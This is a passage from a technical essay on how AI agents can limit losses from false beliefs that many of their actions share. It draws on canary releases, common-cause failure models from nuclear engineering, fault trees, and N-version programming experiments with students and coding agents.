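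Checks can also reject true beliefs. If the check above also failed 10% of true beliefs, a belief that failed it would still be 79% likely to be true. The agent should still hold off, because these actions, like the deletions in the Kelly example, break even only when the belief is about 91% likely to be true. False rejections can even make extra checks harmful. Han shows that if fewer right answers than wrong ones nearly always pass, further checks eventually filter out right answers faster than wrong ones.

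A weak check is useless when the stakes are high enough. A pass on the original check, the one without false alarms, leaves odds of 38 to 1 that the belief is true. If each failure lost more than 38 times what a success gained, even a pass would not justify taking all 1,000 actions, and the agent would need a better test or a smaller first step. Wang and colleagues prove a general version for imperfect checks that take few enough resources to be worth using at all. As the possible loss grows, the best decision changes from acting without a check, to checking first, to declining without a check.

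### When a small first step does not protect the agent

In a staged action, the agent does a small part of the work and checks the result before doing more. This relies on the first cases resembling the rest. A cautious agent working on databases, for example, may well start with the smallest and oldest, and then it learns mostly about those. It would get better evidence by choosing the trial cases at random from the whole set.

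Testing a judgment in stages works only if failures are visible. If an agent deletes records that a company consults only for its yearly audit, every deletion looks successful until the audit, which may be eleven months away. Until then, the agent could work in fifty stages without learning whether any of the deletions was a mistake.

An irreversible first action is acceptable if the loss is small, as when the agent loses 10 to protect 10,000. Acting in stages doesn't help if the first action does most of the damage. For example, an agent that publishes one confidential file to see whether anyone objects has already leaked it. The agent then has to test the belief without acting on it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require any system that agents operate to offer a dry run, which predicts what an action would do without doing it.

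An observation can do more harm than good if it removes an option. For instance, a buyer who opens a sealed part to inspect it may lose the right to return it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests language-model agents in situations where observations sometimes remove options in this way.

Trying one action first helps less when the belief holds in only some cases. Suppose that, if the belief is false, only a fifth of the 1,000 actions fail. Each action then loses 1.2 on average, so the agent should still stop if it learns the belief is false. But a single trial reveals the problem only one time in five, so trying one action before taking the rest is now worth 902, barely more than the 890 from taking all of them at once.

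### When growing batches are better

The agent can do much better if it takes 1 action, then 10, then 100, then the remaining 889, and stops if a batch contains any failure. That plan is worth 948.9 with three pauses, while a single trial of 30 actions is worth 948.1 with one pause. But 30 is a good size only because we know that a fifth of the actions would fail. If all of them would fail, the trial of 30 is worth 935 and the growing batches are worth 949.5. Growing batches are therefore better than a single trial when pauses cause little disruption and the agent does not know how often acting on a false belief would produce a visible failure. Detecting rare failures takes a large sample under either plan. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one action in 100, the agent has to try 299 actions.

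Statisticians study a related question as the batched bandit problem. A decision maker chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average payoffs, but sees results only at the end of each batch. Regret is how far its payoff falls short of what it would get by always choosing the best option. *Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) shows that a few batches of the right sizes do almost as well as learning after every choice. For T choices between two options, the paper's upper bound on regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) with two batches, T^(4/7) with three and T^(8/15) with four, compared with T^(1/2) when the decision maker sees each result immediately. With a million choices, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are about 10,000, 2,700, 1,600 and 1,000. Earlier work on two or three batches set the size of the first batch at around the square root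 of T, and Perchet and colleagues agree up to a logarithmic factor.

*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) analyses a method that drops the clearly worse options after each batch of actions and then repeats with a larger batch. The number of batches it needs grows only with the logarithm of T, the total number of actions. Batches should grow in a way that keeps any single batch from dominating the total loss, a principle given in *Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025). The plan above roughly follows this principle. A false belief has an 80% chance of surviving the first trial and a 9% chance of surviving the first 11 actions, so the batch of 10 and the batch of 100 add about equally to the expected loss. However, these results concern total performance over many choices and do not protect an agent from one disastrous action.

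### Canary releases and error budgets

When software operators release a change, every server that receives it depends on their judgment that it works. If they release it everywhere at once, any fault spreads everywhere too, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, often use a canary release instead, in which they give the change to a small part of the service for a limited time and compare that part with the rest. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail.

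Google gives no formula for the size of the trial group or the length of the trial, but both should be great enough to represent the full release. A service that gets varied requests therefore needs more traffic in its trial, and a busy service gets enough sooner. A trial at a quiet hour will probably miss faults that appear only under heavy load. A team that releases daily can't run week-long trials, since Google advises running only one at a time. If a single job takes hours, as video encoding can, the trial must last at least that long. Google also suggests starting with a small stage to check for obvious problems such as crashes, then moving to larger ones. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* adds that stages should cover different regions, and that operators who see something unexpected should undo the change first and diagnose it afterwards.

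According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, teams usually settle such questions informally and can rarely prove that their balance is the best one. To make the negotiation more objective, Google uses error budgets, which set the share of requests a service may fail over a given period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service with a 99.9% target and a million requests in four weeks, which allows 1,000 errors. If the service exceeds that, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs.

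The exposure rule shows how a canary protects this budget. A million requests in four weeks is about 1,500 an hour. A full release that fails 20% of them uses about 300 errors, or 30% of the budget, every hour until someone notices. A canary that receives 5% of requests uses about 15 errors an hour, or 1.5% of the budget. Thurgood's policy requires a postmortem, a written review of what went wrong, for any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget.

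An error budget is weaker than an exposure cap because it stops new releases only after errors occur, and one bad release can exceed it. It also suits some harms better than others. *Embracing Risk* contrasts a contacts app that fails to display profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else, which would justify shutting down the whole service. The calculation for canaries likewise covers only availability, not incidents such as data leaks.

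The evidence that canaries work comes mostly from the companies that use them. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of outages from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37% to new program versions and 31% to configuration changes, both of which canaries can test. In *Canary Analysis Service*, Davidovič and Beyer (2018) describe Google's system, which judges hundreds of thousands of changes a day, each on at least five minutes of data. They report that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and that groups that don't use it have noticeably more postmortems. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley cite an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

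None of these figures comes from a controlled experiment, and groups that use the system may differ from the others in many ways. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that "impact analysis is very hard". Their team considered deliberately ignoring some failed canaries to see what happened, but did not expect a clear answer because many other things affect how bad an outage gets. They chose to study large outages that the system could have prevented but did not.

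They also describe how people can defeat the system. Some users have ignored a failed canary and released a broken version. Others may keep retrying a dangerous change until the system, which learns what is normal from past results, stops flagging it.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect that as AI multiplies the number of software changes, standard canaries and waiting periods "will become bottlenecks", and they propose automated checks that adjust the pace of each release. Faster analysis speeds up detection only for faults that have already produced some sign. If a program runs out of memory over two days, a five-minute trial will miss the problem however good the analysis is.

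A canary comparison can also be misleading when the canary shares a database or network with the rest of the service. If the new version damages a shared database, the canary and the rest of the service both get worse, and the comparison may show no difference. Google therefore advises operators to check the service against fixed targets as well.

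## What reliability engineering knows about failures with a shared cause

Nuclear engineers found decades ago that emergency equipment can fail together from a shared cause. A plant that needs one pump to cool its reactor installs two, because if each fails to start once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both should fail only once in 10,000. In practice, pairs of pumps fail together more often than that, because they usually share a design, a building and a crew that maintains both using the same written procedure. If the procedure is wrong, the crew can disable both pumps by following it.

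In a common-cause failure, two or more components fail because of one shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, date the first guidance on modelling such failures to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and note that engineers still have no generally accepted definition. Most definitions require the failures to happen close enough together to threaten the system. Smith and Watson's 1980 definition also excludes cascades, in which one failed component brings down the next. If ten deletions go wrong because the agent was mistaken about the backup, that is a common-cause failure. If the first deletion crashes a service that the other nine need, that is a cascade, and testing the agent's belief about the backup would not have prevented it.

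Engineers divide the shared cause into two parts. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, defines the root cause as the reason a component failed and the coupling factor as the reason several did. If several gas detectors in one room fail, the root cause may be damp air, and the coupling factor is their shared location. The detectors may fail a long time apart, so an inspector who finds the first faulty one can still protect the others. For the ten deletions, the root cause is a misread log line, and the coupling factor is that all ten rely on the same reading of it. The agent can address the root cause by reading the log more carefully, or the coupling factor by finding different evidence for some of the deletions.

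### The beta-factor model

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It splits a component's failure probability Q into a part that strikes the component alone and a part that strikes every component at once:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. A duplicated system fails if both components fail separately or if the shared cause strikes, so its failure probability is about

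((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If Q is 0.01 and β is 5%, this comes to 0.00009 + 0.0005, or about 0.0006. Further copies barely help:

| Copies | Failure probability if independent | With a β of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |

The failure probability stays above βQ, which is 0.0005, however many copies the engineers install. When failures are rare, β nearly equals the error correlation r. An error correlation of only 5% makes this pair six times as likely to fail as an independent one.

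Shared causes account for a larger share of the risk as components improve. With the same β, they produce 36% of a pair's failures if each component fails once in 10 attempts, 85% if it fails once in 100 and 98% if it fails once in 1,000. In *An extension to the Alpha Factor method*, Torabi and Čepin find the same pattern in systems of two, three and four components. An agent that rarely slips in any single action should therefore expect most of its remaining large losses to come from beliefs that many of its actions share.

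Emergency pumps stand idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the next test. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average probability that both components of a pair are out of action when the plant needs them:

((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

where λ is the rate at which hidden faults arise and τ is the time between tests. Testing twice as often cuts the first term to a quarter but the second only to a half. Frequent tests thus do less against shared faults than against separate ones, though they still help.

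### When a shared cause affects only some components

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component. Rausand points out that the model therefore cannot represent an event that disables two components out of three. An agent's false belief can also have a partial effect. For example, an agent may wrongly believe that a backup exists, but the missing backup may matter only for files that nobody else has copied.

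The alpha-factor model instead sorts failure events by size. For a group of m components, αk is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components failed from one cause. If nk is the number of such events, the estimate is

αk = nk / (n1 + n2 + … + nm)

Suppose the records for groups of three show 100 failure events: 95 that disabled one component, 3 that disabled two and 2 that disabled all three. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The events contain 95 + 6 + 6 = 107 component failures, of which 12, or 11%, had a shared cause, so β is 0.11. If each component fails with probability 0.01, the two models give different answers:

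| The system fails if | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
|---|---|---|
| All three components fail | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| At least two components fail | 0.0014 | 0.0016 |

The beta-factor model overstates the chance that a shared cause disables every component and understates the chance that it disables two. A Norwegian method that Rausand and Lundteigen describe corrects for this roughly, by halving the term for shared-cause failures in a system that needs one of its three components to work and doubling it in a system that needs two of three.

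Another model treats shared causes as shocks. Each shock has the same probability of disabling each component, independently of the other components. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, engineers test a three-component system once a year, and the system works as long as one component does. Shocks cause 29% of each component's failures but 94% of the system's, although a shock disables all three components less than 1% of the time. The frequency of shocks is hard to estimate because engineers also have to count the ones that did no damage. The same problem arises with agents, since a false belief that does no harm seldom appears in an incident report.

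### What operating records show

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of common-cause failures at American power plants. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, use it to estimate alpha factors for many kinds of equipment. These are some of the shares of failure events that disable a whole group:

| Equipment | Both of two | All four of four |
|---|---|---|
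| Starting estimate, before any data | 2.0% | 0.25% |
| Motor-driven pumps that fail to start | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Motor-operated valves that move when they should not | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Water-intake screens that clog in extreme conditions | 15.3% | 2.5% |

The pump figures are based on four common-cause events in 15 years, compared with about 340 independent failures. For a pair of pumps, the 90% interval for the share of failures with a common cause runs from 0.2% to 2.6%, so the true share could easily be twice the estimate or half of it.

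Such events are also becoming rarer, with 164 in the database from 1997 to 2001 and 13 from 2017 to 2020. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that the decline makes the estimates increasingly difficult and may call for a new method. Of the 405 events between 1997 and 2020, only 69 were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed outright, at about the same time and from a clearly shared cause. The beta-factor model's all-or-nothing assumption was therefore wrong for about five events in six.

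When data are thin, Ma and Kvarfordt start from an estimate based on the whole industry's records and adjust it as evidence arrives. For a pair of components, the starting estimate has the same weight as 23 failure events, with about half an event counted as common-cause, which gives the 2.0% in the table. The records for steam-driven main feedwater pumps contain no common-cause events. Five independent failures to start lower the estimate for these pumps to 1.7%, and 62 independent failures to run lower it to 0.55%. If a kind of equipment has no failures on record, the published value is the starting estimate.

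The choice of which records to count can greatly change the estimate. An earlier version of the report put the figure for another kind of steam-driven pump at 0.57%, partly because it counted 60 independent failures. But only five reactors in the database have two or more of these pumps, and pumps cannot fail together in a reactor that has only one. Once Ma and Kvarfordt removed the other reactors, no failures to start remained, and the estimate rose almost fourfold, to 2.05%. An agent would make the same mistake if it took a long run of unrelated successes as evidence that its actions do not fail together.

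How often a failure is shared also depends on its cause. In Ma and colleagues' industry-wide starting estimates, failures caused by the surroundings disable several components two to three times as often as failures in general. Failures that begin inside one component do so about half as often as failures in general.

The process industry, which includes oil, gas and chemicals, relies more on checklists. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, includes one with 37 questions on topics such as separation, training and testing. The answers produce a β between 0.5% and 5% for the units that decide when to shut a process down, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores look arbitrary, and that a plant can make one or two of the recommended improvements without changing its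 β. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from 0.1% to 30% and rests entirely on expert judgment. Zitrou (2006), in *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures*, explains that scoring a system's defences is appealing because limited data make the parameters of every common cause failure model hard to estimate.

Field records suggest that beta factors borrowed from other sources can be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derived beta factors and checklists from operating experience in the Norwegian petroleum industry. The project reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six facilities, and its beta factors were higher than those in many other data sources. The industry's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) updated its beta factors again after greatly expanding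 its data.

Anyone who bases a budget for agents on such rates will have less data. The nuclear regulator can pool 15 years of records because pumps change slowly, but developers replace language models within months, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

### Extending the model to software

Pumps of the same design wear out at different times, but copies of a program respond identically to the same input, so a hidden defect disables every copy that receives the input that triggers it. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate β for such failures. They had too little operating data, so they adapted a hardware scoring scheme in which an analyst rates eight features, such as diversity, testing and safety culture.

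Shorthill and colleagues estimated β, the share of failures that have a shared cause, for eight identical processors that decide when a reactor should shut down. The β for a failure of all eight was 4.5% for hardware and 42.9% for software. The processors work in four pairs, and each pair receives signals from its own sensors, so some inputs would trigger a software defect in only one pair. They assigned another 56.8% of software failures to such cases, which leaves 0.3% that would affect a single processor.

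These figures are expert judgments, not measurements. Shorthill and colleagues expected identical programs to fail together, so they raised the scheme's upper limit for β from 0.3 to 0.999 and gave the most weight to diversity and similarity of inputs. The high result largely follows from those choices. Their assumption is reasonable for identical programs, but we can't infer from it how often two runs of a language model would make the same mistake.

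Ma and colleagues distinguish between redundant copies of a program that fail together and a failure in one digital system that disables several components that depend on it. For the second kind, they recommend writing each dependency into the model instead of estimating a percentage (β). A false belief behind many actions resembles the second kind. If the agent records which actions depend on the belief, it can trace the shared failure directly without estimating β.

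### Fault trees and cut sets

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. Suppose an agent copies a company's files to a new server, checks the copy, makes a backup and then erases the old server. It uses one list of files throughout. The unwanted event is that the company loses some files, and four things can go wrong:

| Failure | Probability |
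|---|---|
| C: the copying fails | 0.02 |
| V: the check would miss a faulty copy | 0.10 |
| B: the backup fails | 0.05 |
| L: the list leaves out some files | 0.01 |

The company loses files only if the copy, the check and the backup all fail to protect them. Each can fail for its own reason or because the list is incomplete. If a file is missing from the list, the agent neither copies it nor backs it up, and the check does not look for it. With + for "or" and × for "and", the tree is

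loss = (C + L) × (V + L) × (B + L)

Multiplying this out gives eight combinations. One is C × V × B, and the other seven all contain L. Since L alone is enough to cause the loss, whatever else those seven contain is redundant, and the tree reduces to

loss = L + (C × V × B)

A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together cause the unwanted event, but would not cause it if any one of them were missing. This tree has two, {L} and {C, V, B}. The probability of a loss is about 0.01 + 0.0001, or about 1 in 100. An auditor who knew how often each of the three safeguards fails, but treated those failures as independent, would estimate 2 in 10,000, about 50 times too low. Adding a fourth safeguard that used the same list would barely help, because L would still cause a loss by itself.

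Torabi and Čepin show how much such a cut set can matter in a real design. They model a system that sprays water inside a reactor building after an accident to keep the pressure down. It has four parallel lines, any one of which is enough in their model. If all failures are independent, every cut set needs four separate failures, and the system fails about once in 4 trillion cases. They then add two groups of four valves, each group with a shared cause that can disable all four lines. The failure probability rises roughly 8,000-fold, to about 1 in 500 million, and those two causes account for nearly all of it. The share of the risk that comes from all four pumps failing to start drops from 52% to 0.01%.

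That ranking depends on the analysts' inputs. Torabi and Čepin gave shared causes only to the valves, so their result does not show that valves are more dangerous than pumps. The failure probability was 2.5 times lower when they used alpha factors from 2009 instead of 2020. A fault tree also does not reveal a shared belief that nobody thought to include.

### Measuring how much a belief matters

An importance measure ranks the events in a fault tree. In 1969 the statistician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed comparing the probability of the unwanted event if a given failure is certain with its probability if that failure is impossible:

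| Failure | Chance of loss if it is certain | Chance of loss if it is impossible | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: list | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| C: copying | 0.0150 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| B: backup | 0.0120 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| V: check | 0.0110 | 0.0100 | 0.0010 |

The list is about 200 times as important as the copying. The importance score does not depend on how likely the list is to be wrong, so even an overconfident agent would see that everything relies on the list. If losing the files would cost the company $100,000, multiplying that loss by the list's importance gives almost exactly $100,000, which is the agent's correlated exposure to its belief about the list.

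To decide what to test, the agent should multiply the loss from each failure by the chance of that failure. A perfect test of the list before the agent starts would reduce the expected loss by about $1,000, and a perfect test of the copying would reduce it by about $10. Copying fails twice as often, so an agent that compared only failure rates would wrongly choose to test the copying.

### Tracing what a false belief supports

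A fault tree shows in advance which beliefs matter. During the work, the agent also has to know what to reconsider when one of them turns out to be false. In 1986 the computer scientist Johan de Kleer described the assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that tracks this for a separate reasoning program. It labels each conclusion with every minimal set of assumptions that supports it.

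In the migration, the agent assumes that the list is complete (l), that the copying worked (c), that the check would catch a faulty copy (v) and that the backup worked (b). It concludes that erasing the old server will lose no files. This follows from l together with any one of the other three, so the label is

{l, c}, {l, v}, {l, b}

Each assumption starts with a label containing one set, which holds only that assumption. When the agent draws a conclusion from several premises, the system merges one set from each premise's label, in every possible combination. It then removes any set already found to be contradictory, and any set that contains a smaller one, because the extra assumptions are unnecessary. If the agent has several arguments for the same conclusion, the label keeps the sets from all of them.

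If the agent discovers that the backup failed, the system removes every set that contains b, but {l, c} and {l, v} still support the conclusion. If the agent instead discovers that the list was incomplete, the system removes all three sets and the conclusion loses its support. Every other conclusion that needs l also loses its support, such as that the staff can start using the new server or that the company can cancel its contract for the old one. The agent does not have to search its history for these conclusions.

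The labels contain the same information as the cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of assumptions that includes at least one member of every set in the label, and that would no longer do so if any assumption were removed. Here l alone is a minimal cut set, and so is the group of c, v and b.

Evidence often refutes a combination of assumptions without showing which one is false. If the new server holds fewer files than the old one, either the list is incomplete or the copying failed, or both. The system records that l and c contradict each other and removes {l, c}. Two other sets still support the conclusion, but both depend on l, so the agent should check the list before it erases anything.

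One drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with each assumption, so 30 assumptions allow more than a billion sets. A more serious drawback for language-model agents is that the system can trace only the assumptions and reasons that the agent records. If the agent's notes omit the list, the label will be wrong. Language models can also give reasons that did not lead to their answers. Even after withdrawing a conclusion, the system cannot restore files that the agent erased because of it.

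### Which defences carry over to an agent

Some engineering defences make the root causes of failure rarer, and others weaken the coupling between components. Rausand and Lundteigen note that defences of the first kind, such as sturdier components, reduce both separate and shared failures. An agent gets a similar benefit from better evidence, such as the result of a trial restore.

Engineers separate redundant equipment, putting it in different rooms with different power supplies, so that one fire cannot reach all of it. Running a second copy of an agent on another machine gives much less protection. Shorthill and colleagues replaced separation with similarity of inputs in their scoring scheme, because distance affects software only if it changes the conditions in which the program runs. The equivalent of separation for an agent is to give the second copy different evidence and withhold the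 first copy's conclusion. Separation is more useful for limiting damage. If an agent's credentials give it access to only one customer's databases at a time, a false belief can destroy only that customer's data before the agent has to ask for access again.

Diversity means using components that work differently, such as gas detectors based on different physical principles. An agent can vary its evidence more easily than its own reasoning. A file count, a comparison of contents and a trial restore can go wrong for different reasons. But the same model interprets all three results, so if it is wrong about which files the company wants to keep, it will probably misread all of them. Another model or a person may catch the error, depending on how much their mistakes differ from the first model's. Researchers have run experiments to test how much the mistakes in separately written programs differ.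 But according to Rausand and Lundteigen, some industries avoid diversity because it complicates a system and makes maintenance errors more likely.

In staggered testing, engineers test redundant components at different times. Suppose they test each of two pumps once a year. If they test both on the same day, a shared fault stays hidden for six months on average. If they test them six months apart, and check the other pump whenever they find a fault in one, the average falls to three months with the same number of routine tests.

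An agent can spread out its tests in the same way, but this helps mainly with beliefs that can become false during the work. Suppose an agent is deleting 100 databases from what it believes is a test system, and it has time to test that belief five times. If someone could connect the system to live customers at any moment, testing before each batch of 20 deletions limits the damage to 20 databases, while five tests at the start would miss the change. If the system was live from the beginning, the agent needs a test before the first deletion. Later tests then help only if the first one missed the problem and a later one might catch it.

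## Experiments on whether separate judges make the same mistakes

An agent that wants a second opinion on whether a backup is complete can ask another program, another model, or the same model again. The second opinion is less useful the more often both judges are wrong together. Researchers first measured these shared errors in programs written by people. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams write a program to the same specification without consulting one another. A computer then runs every version on each input and accepts the majority's output. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among three fairly good programs would be very reliable.

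### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that a common test would not filter out the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference program.

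Six of the programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, the number of inputs on which two or more failed should have been about 127, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

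Their published counts imply an error correlation of only about 0.02 between two programs picked at random. Because individual programs rarely failed, even this small correlation meant that two programs failed together about 36 times as often as independent ones would have. As with the beta factor for pumps, a small proportion of shared failures matters most when the components are reliable.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misconception. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. Using students at two universities did not prevent the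 shared faults they analysed either, since all of them involved programs from both.

### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students. They argued that the programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 test cases were too few, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults.

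Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that the 200 cases were in addition to the students' own testing, and that their programs failed less often than the programs in the Los Angeles experiments that had published failure rates. The critics also cited a later Los Angeles study in which programs rarely contained identical faults, but that study did not test whether the programs failed on the same inputs. In the 1986 programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the code, often caused failures on the same input.

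In a second experiment, a group led by NASA's David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Nobody knew whether a stricter process would lower the correlation, because no controlled experiment had compared two processes on the same task.

Voting can still help on either side's account. In the 1986 data, a majority vote of three programs failed on average on about 4 inputs in 100,000, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 1 in a million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that these are averages, and that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who builds one trio can't be sure of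 getting the average benefit.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers who never communicated or copied from one another could still fail on the same inputs: some inputs are harder than others. The paper defines a measure of this, which later authors call the difficulty of an input, as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it.

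Suppose several readers judge from logs whether backups are complete. Nine logs in ten are clear, and any one reader has a 1% chance of misjudging them. The tenth is worded confusingly, and any one reader has a 41% chance of misjudging it. On average a reader is wrong 5% of the time. Two readers who work separately are both wrong with probability

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.017

or about once in 60 logs, compared with once in 400 if their errors were independent. On any particular log they do err independently. But if the first reader is wrong, the log is probably one of the confusing ones, and the chance that the second is wrong too rises from 5% to 34%.

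The general formula is

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value we would get if errors were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard, so errors are almost always correlated, even when the work is done independently. In the example, the variance is 0.0144, which gives an error correlation of 0.30.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated how this could affect a safety target of less than one failure in a billion inputs. They assumed a population of programs that each fail on two in 10,000 inputs, with a few inputs on which up to 10% of the programs fail. If the programs failed independently, a vote of five would meet the target. With the assumed variation in difficulty, meeting it would take 17 programs. They had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so the figures only illustrate how large the effect could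 be.

Adding judges can even make a vote worse, because more votes help only on inputs that most judges get right. Suppose that 8% of the logs mislead 60% of readers, and that the rest mislead about 0.2%. A single reader is again wrong 5% of the time. A vote of three is wrong 5.2% of the time, and with very many readers the error rate approaches 8%, because the majority is then wrong on every misleading log.

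### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's judges are all drawn from one population, so what is hard for one is hard for the others. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the judges use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The chance that both fail becomes

(average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

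The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, but it can be zero or negative.

The second reader could try to restore each database instead of reading its log. If the restore test is also wrong 5% of the time, but for reasons unrelated to the wording of the log, both readers are wrong once in 400 cases. If the test's errors happen to fall only on databases with clear logs, both are wrong about once in 2,000 cases, which is less often than if their errors were independent.

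Littlewood and Miller proved that such a result is possible, but it is hard to find in practice. According to a review by Littlewood and colleagues, the two found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the reviewers call rather contrived. Nobody can safely assume a negative correlation for a new system without measuring it.

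A different method also has to be accurate enough. If the restore test were wrong 40% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the log, it and the log reader would both be wrong in 2% of cases. Two log readers are both wrong in only 1.7%, so a second log reader would be the better check. The case for mixing methods is clearest when one correct judge is enough, as when an agent holds off if either check finds a problem. For a majority vote of three, Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can be worse than using the same method for all three, even if each method is equally reliable by itself.

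### When disagreement helps a group

Many people summarise this evidence as "diversity is good". For numerical estimates there is an exact version of the idea, which Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1995. If a group's estimate is the average of its members' estimates, then

group's squared error = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from the group's estimate

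The last term measures how much the members disagree. Suppose three agents estimate how many customers an outage affected, and the true number is 100. They estimate 90, 100 and 140, so the group's estimate, which is their average, is 110. The members' average squared error is 567, and their disagreement, which is their average squared distance from 110, is 467. The group's squared error is the difference, 100. It always equals this difference, and disagreement can't be negative, so the group can never do worse than its average member.

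But disagreement can't increase while everything else stays fixed. If the third agent's answer worsens from 140 to 200, disagreement rises fivefold, to 2,467. The members' average error rises even more, to 3,367, so the group's error goes from 100 to 900.

Danny Wood and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended this from squared error to a wide family of error measures, including one commonly used to score probabilities. They showed that a group's expected error equals the members' average bias (errors that persist however the members are trained) plus their average variance (errors that depend on the particular training) minus their diversity. A change that makes members more diverse may also raise their bias or variance, so a designer has to trade the three off.

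For votes that are simply right or wrong, they found that even the minus sign is not guaranteed, and disagreement can raise the group's error. Two teams of three that answer ten yes-or-no questions show how:

| Number of questions | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 2 | 4 |
| Two right, one wrong | 6 | 0 |
| One right, two wrong | 0 | 6 |
| All three wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Majority right | 8 | 4 |

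If the members take equal turns at being the odd one out, every member of both teams gets six questions right, and both teams split on six questions. Yet the first team's vote is right on eight questions and the second team's on only four. An agent that picked its judges by how often they disagree could not tell these teams apart. It needs to know whether one judge or most of them are wrong when they disagree.

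### Programs written by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the 1986 experiment with language models as the programmers. Programs were written from the original specification using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of them passed the 200 acceptance cases. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

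That excess looks misleadingly mild next to the one for the students' programs because one very poor program failed 10,469 times, which raised the number of coincidences expected by chance. Among the programs in Pascal alone, 3 coincidences were expected by chance and 419 occurred.

The main cause was one mistake in geometry. The task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents. Ron and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, where both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

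Voting still helped on average. A majority vote of three programs failed 131 times in a million, compared with 387 for a single program, and 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the method is useful. But much of the improvement in the mean comes from outvoting the one very poor program. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios still failed 419 times, and a vote can't correct a geometrical mistake that two members of a trio share.

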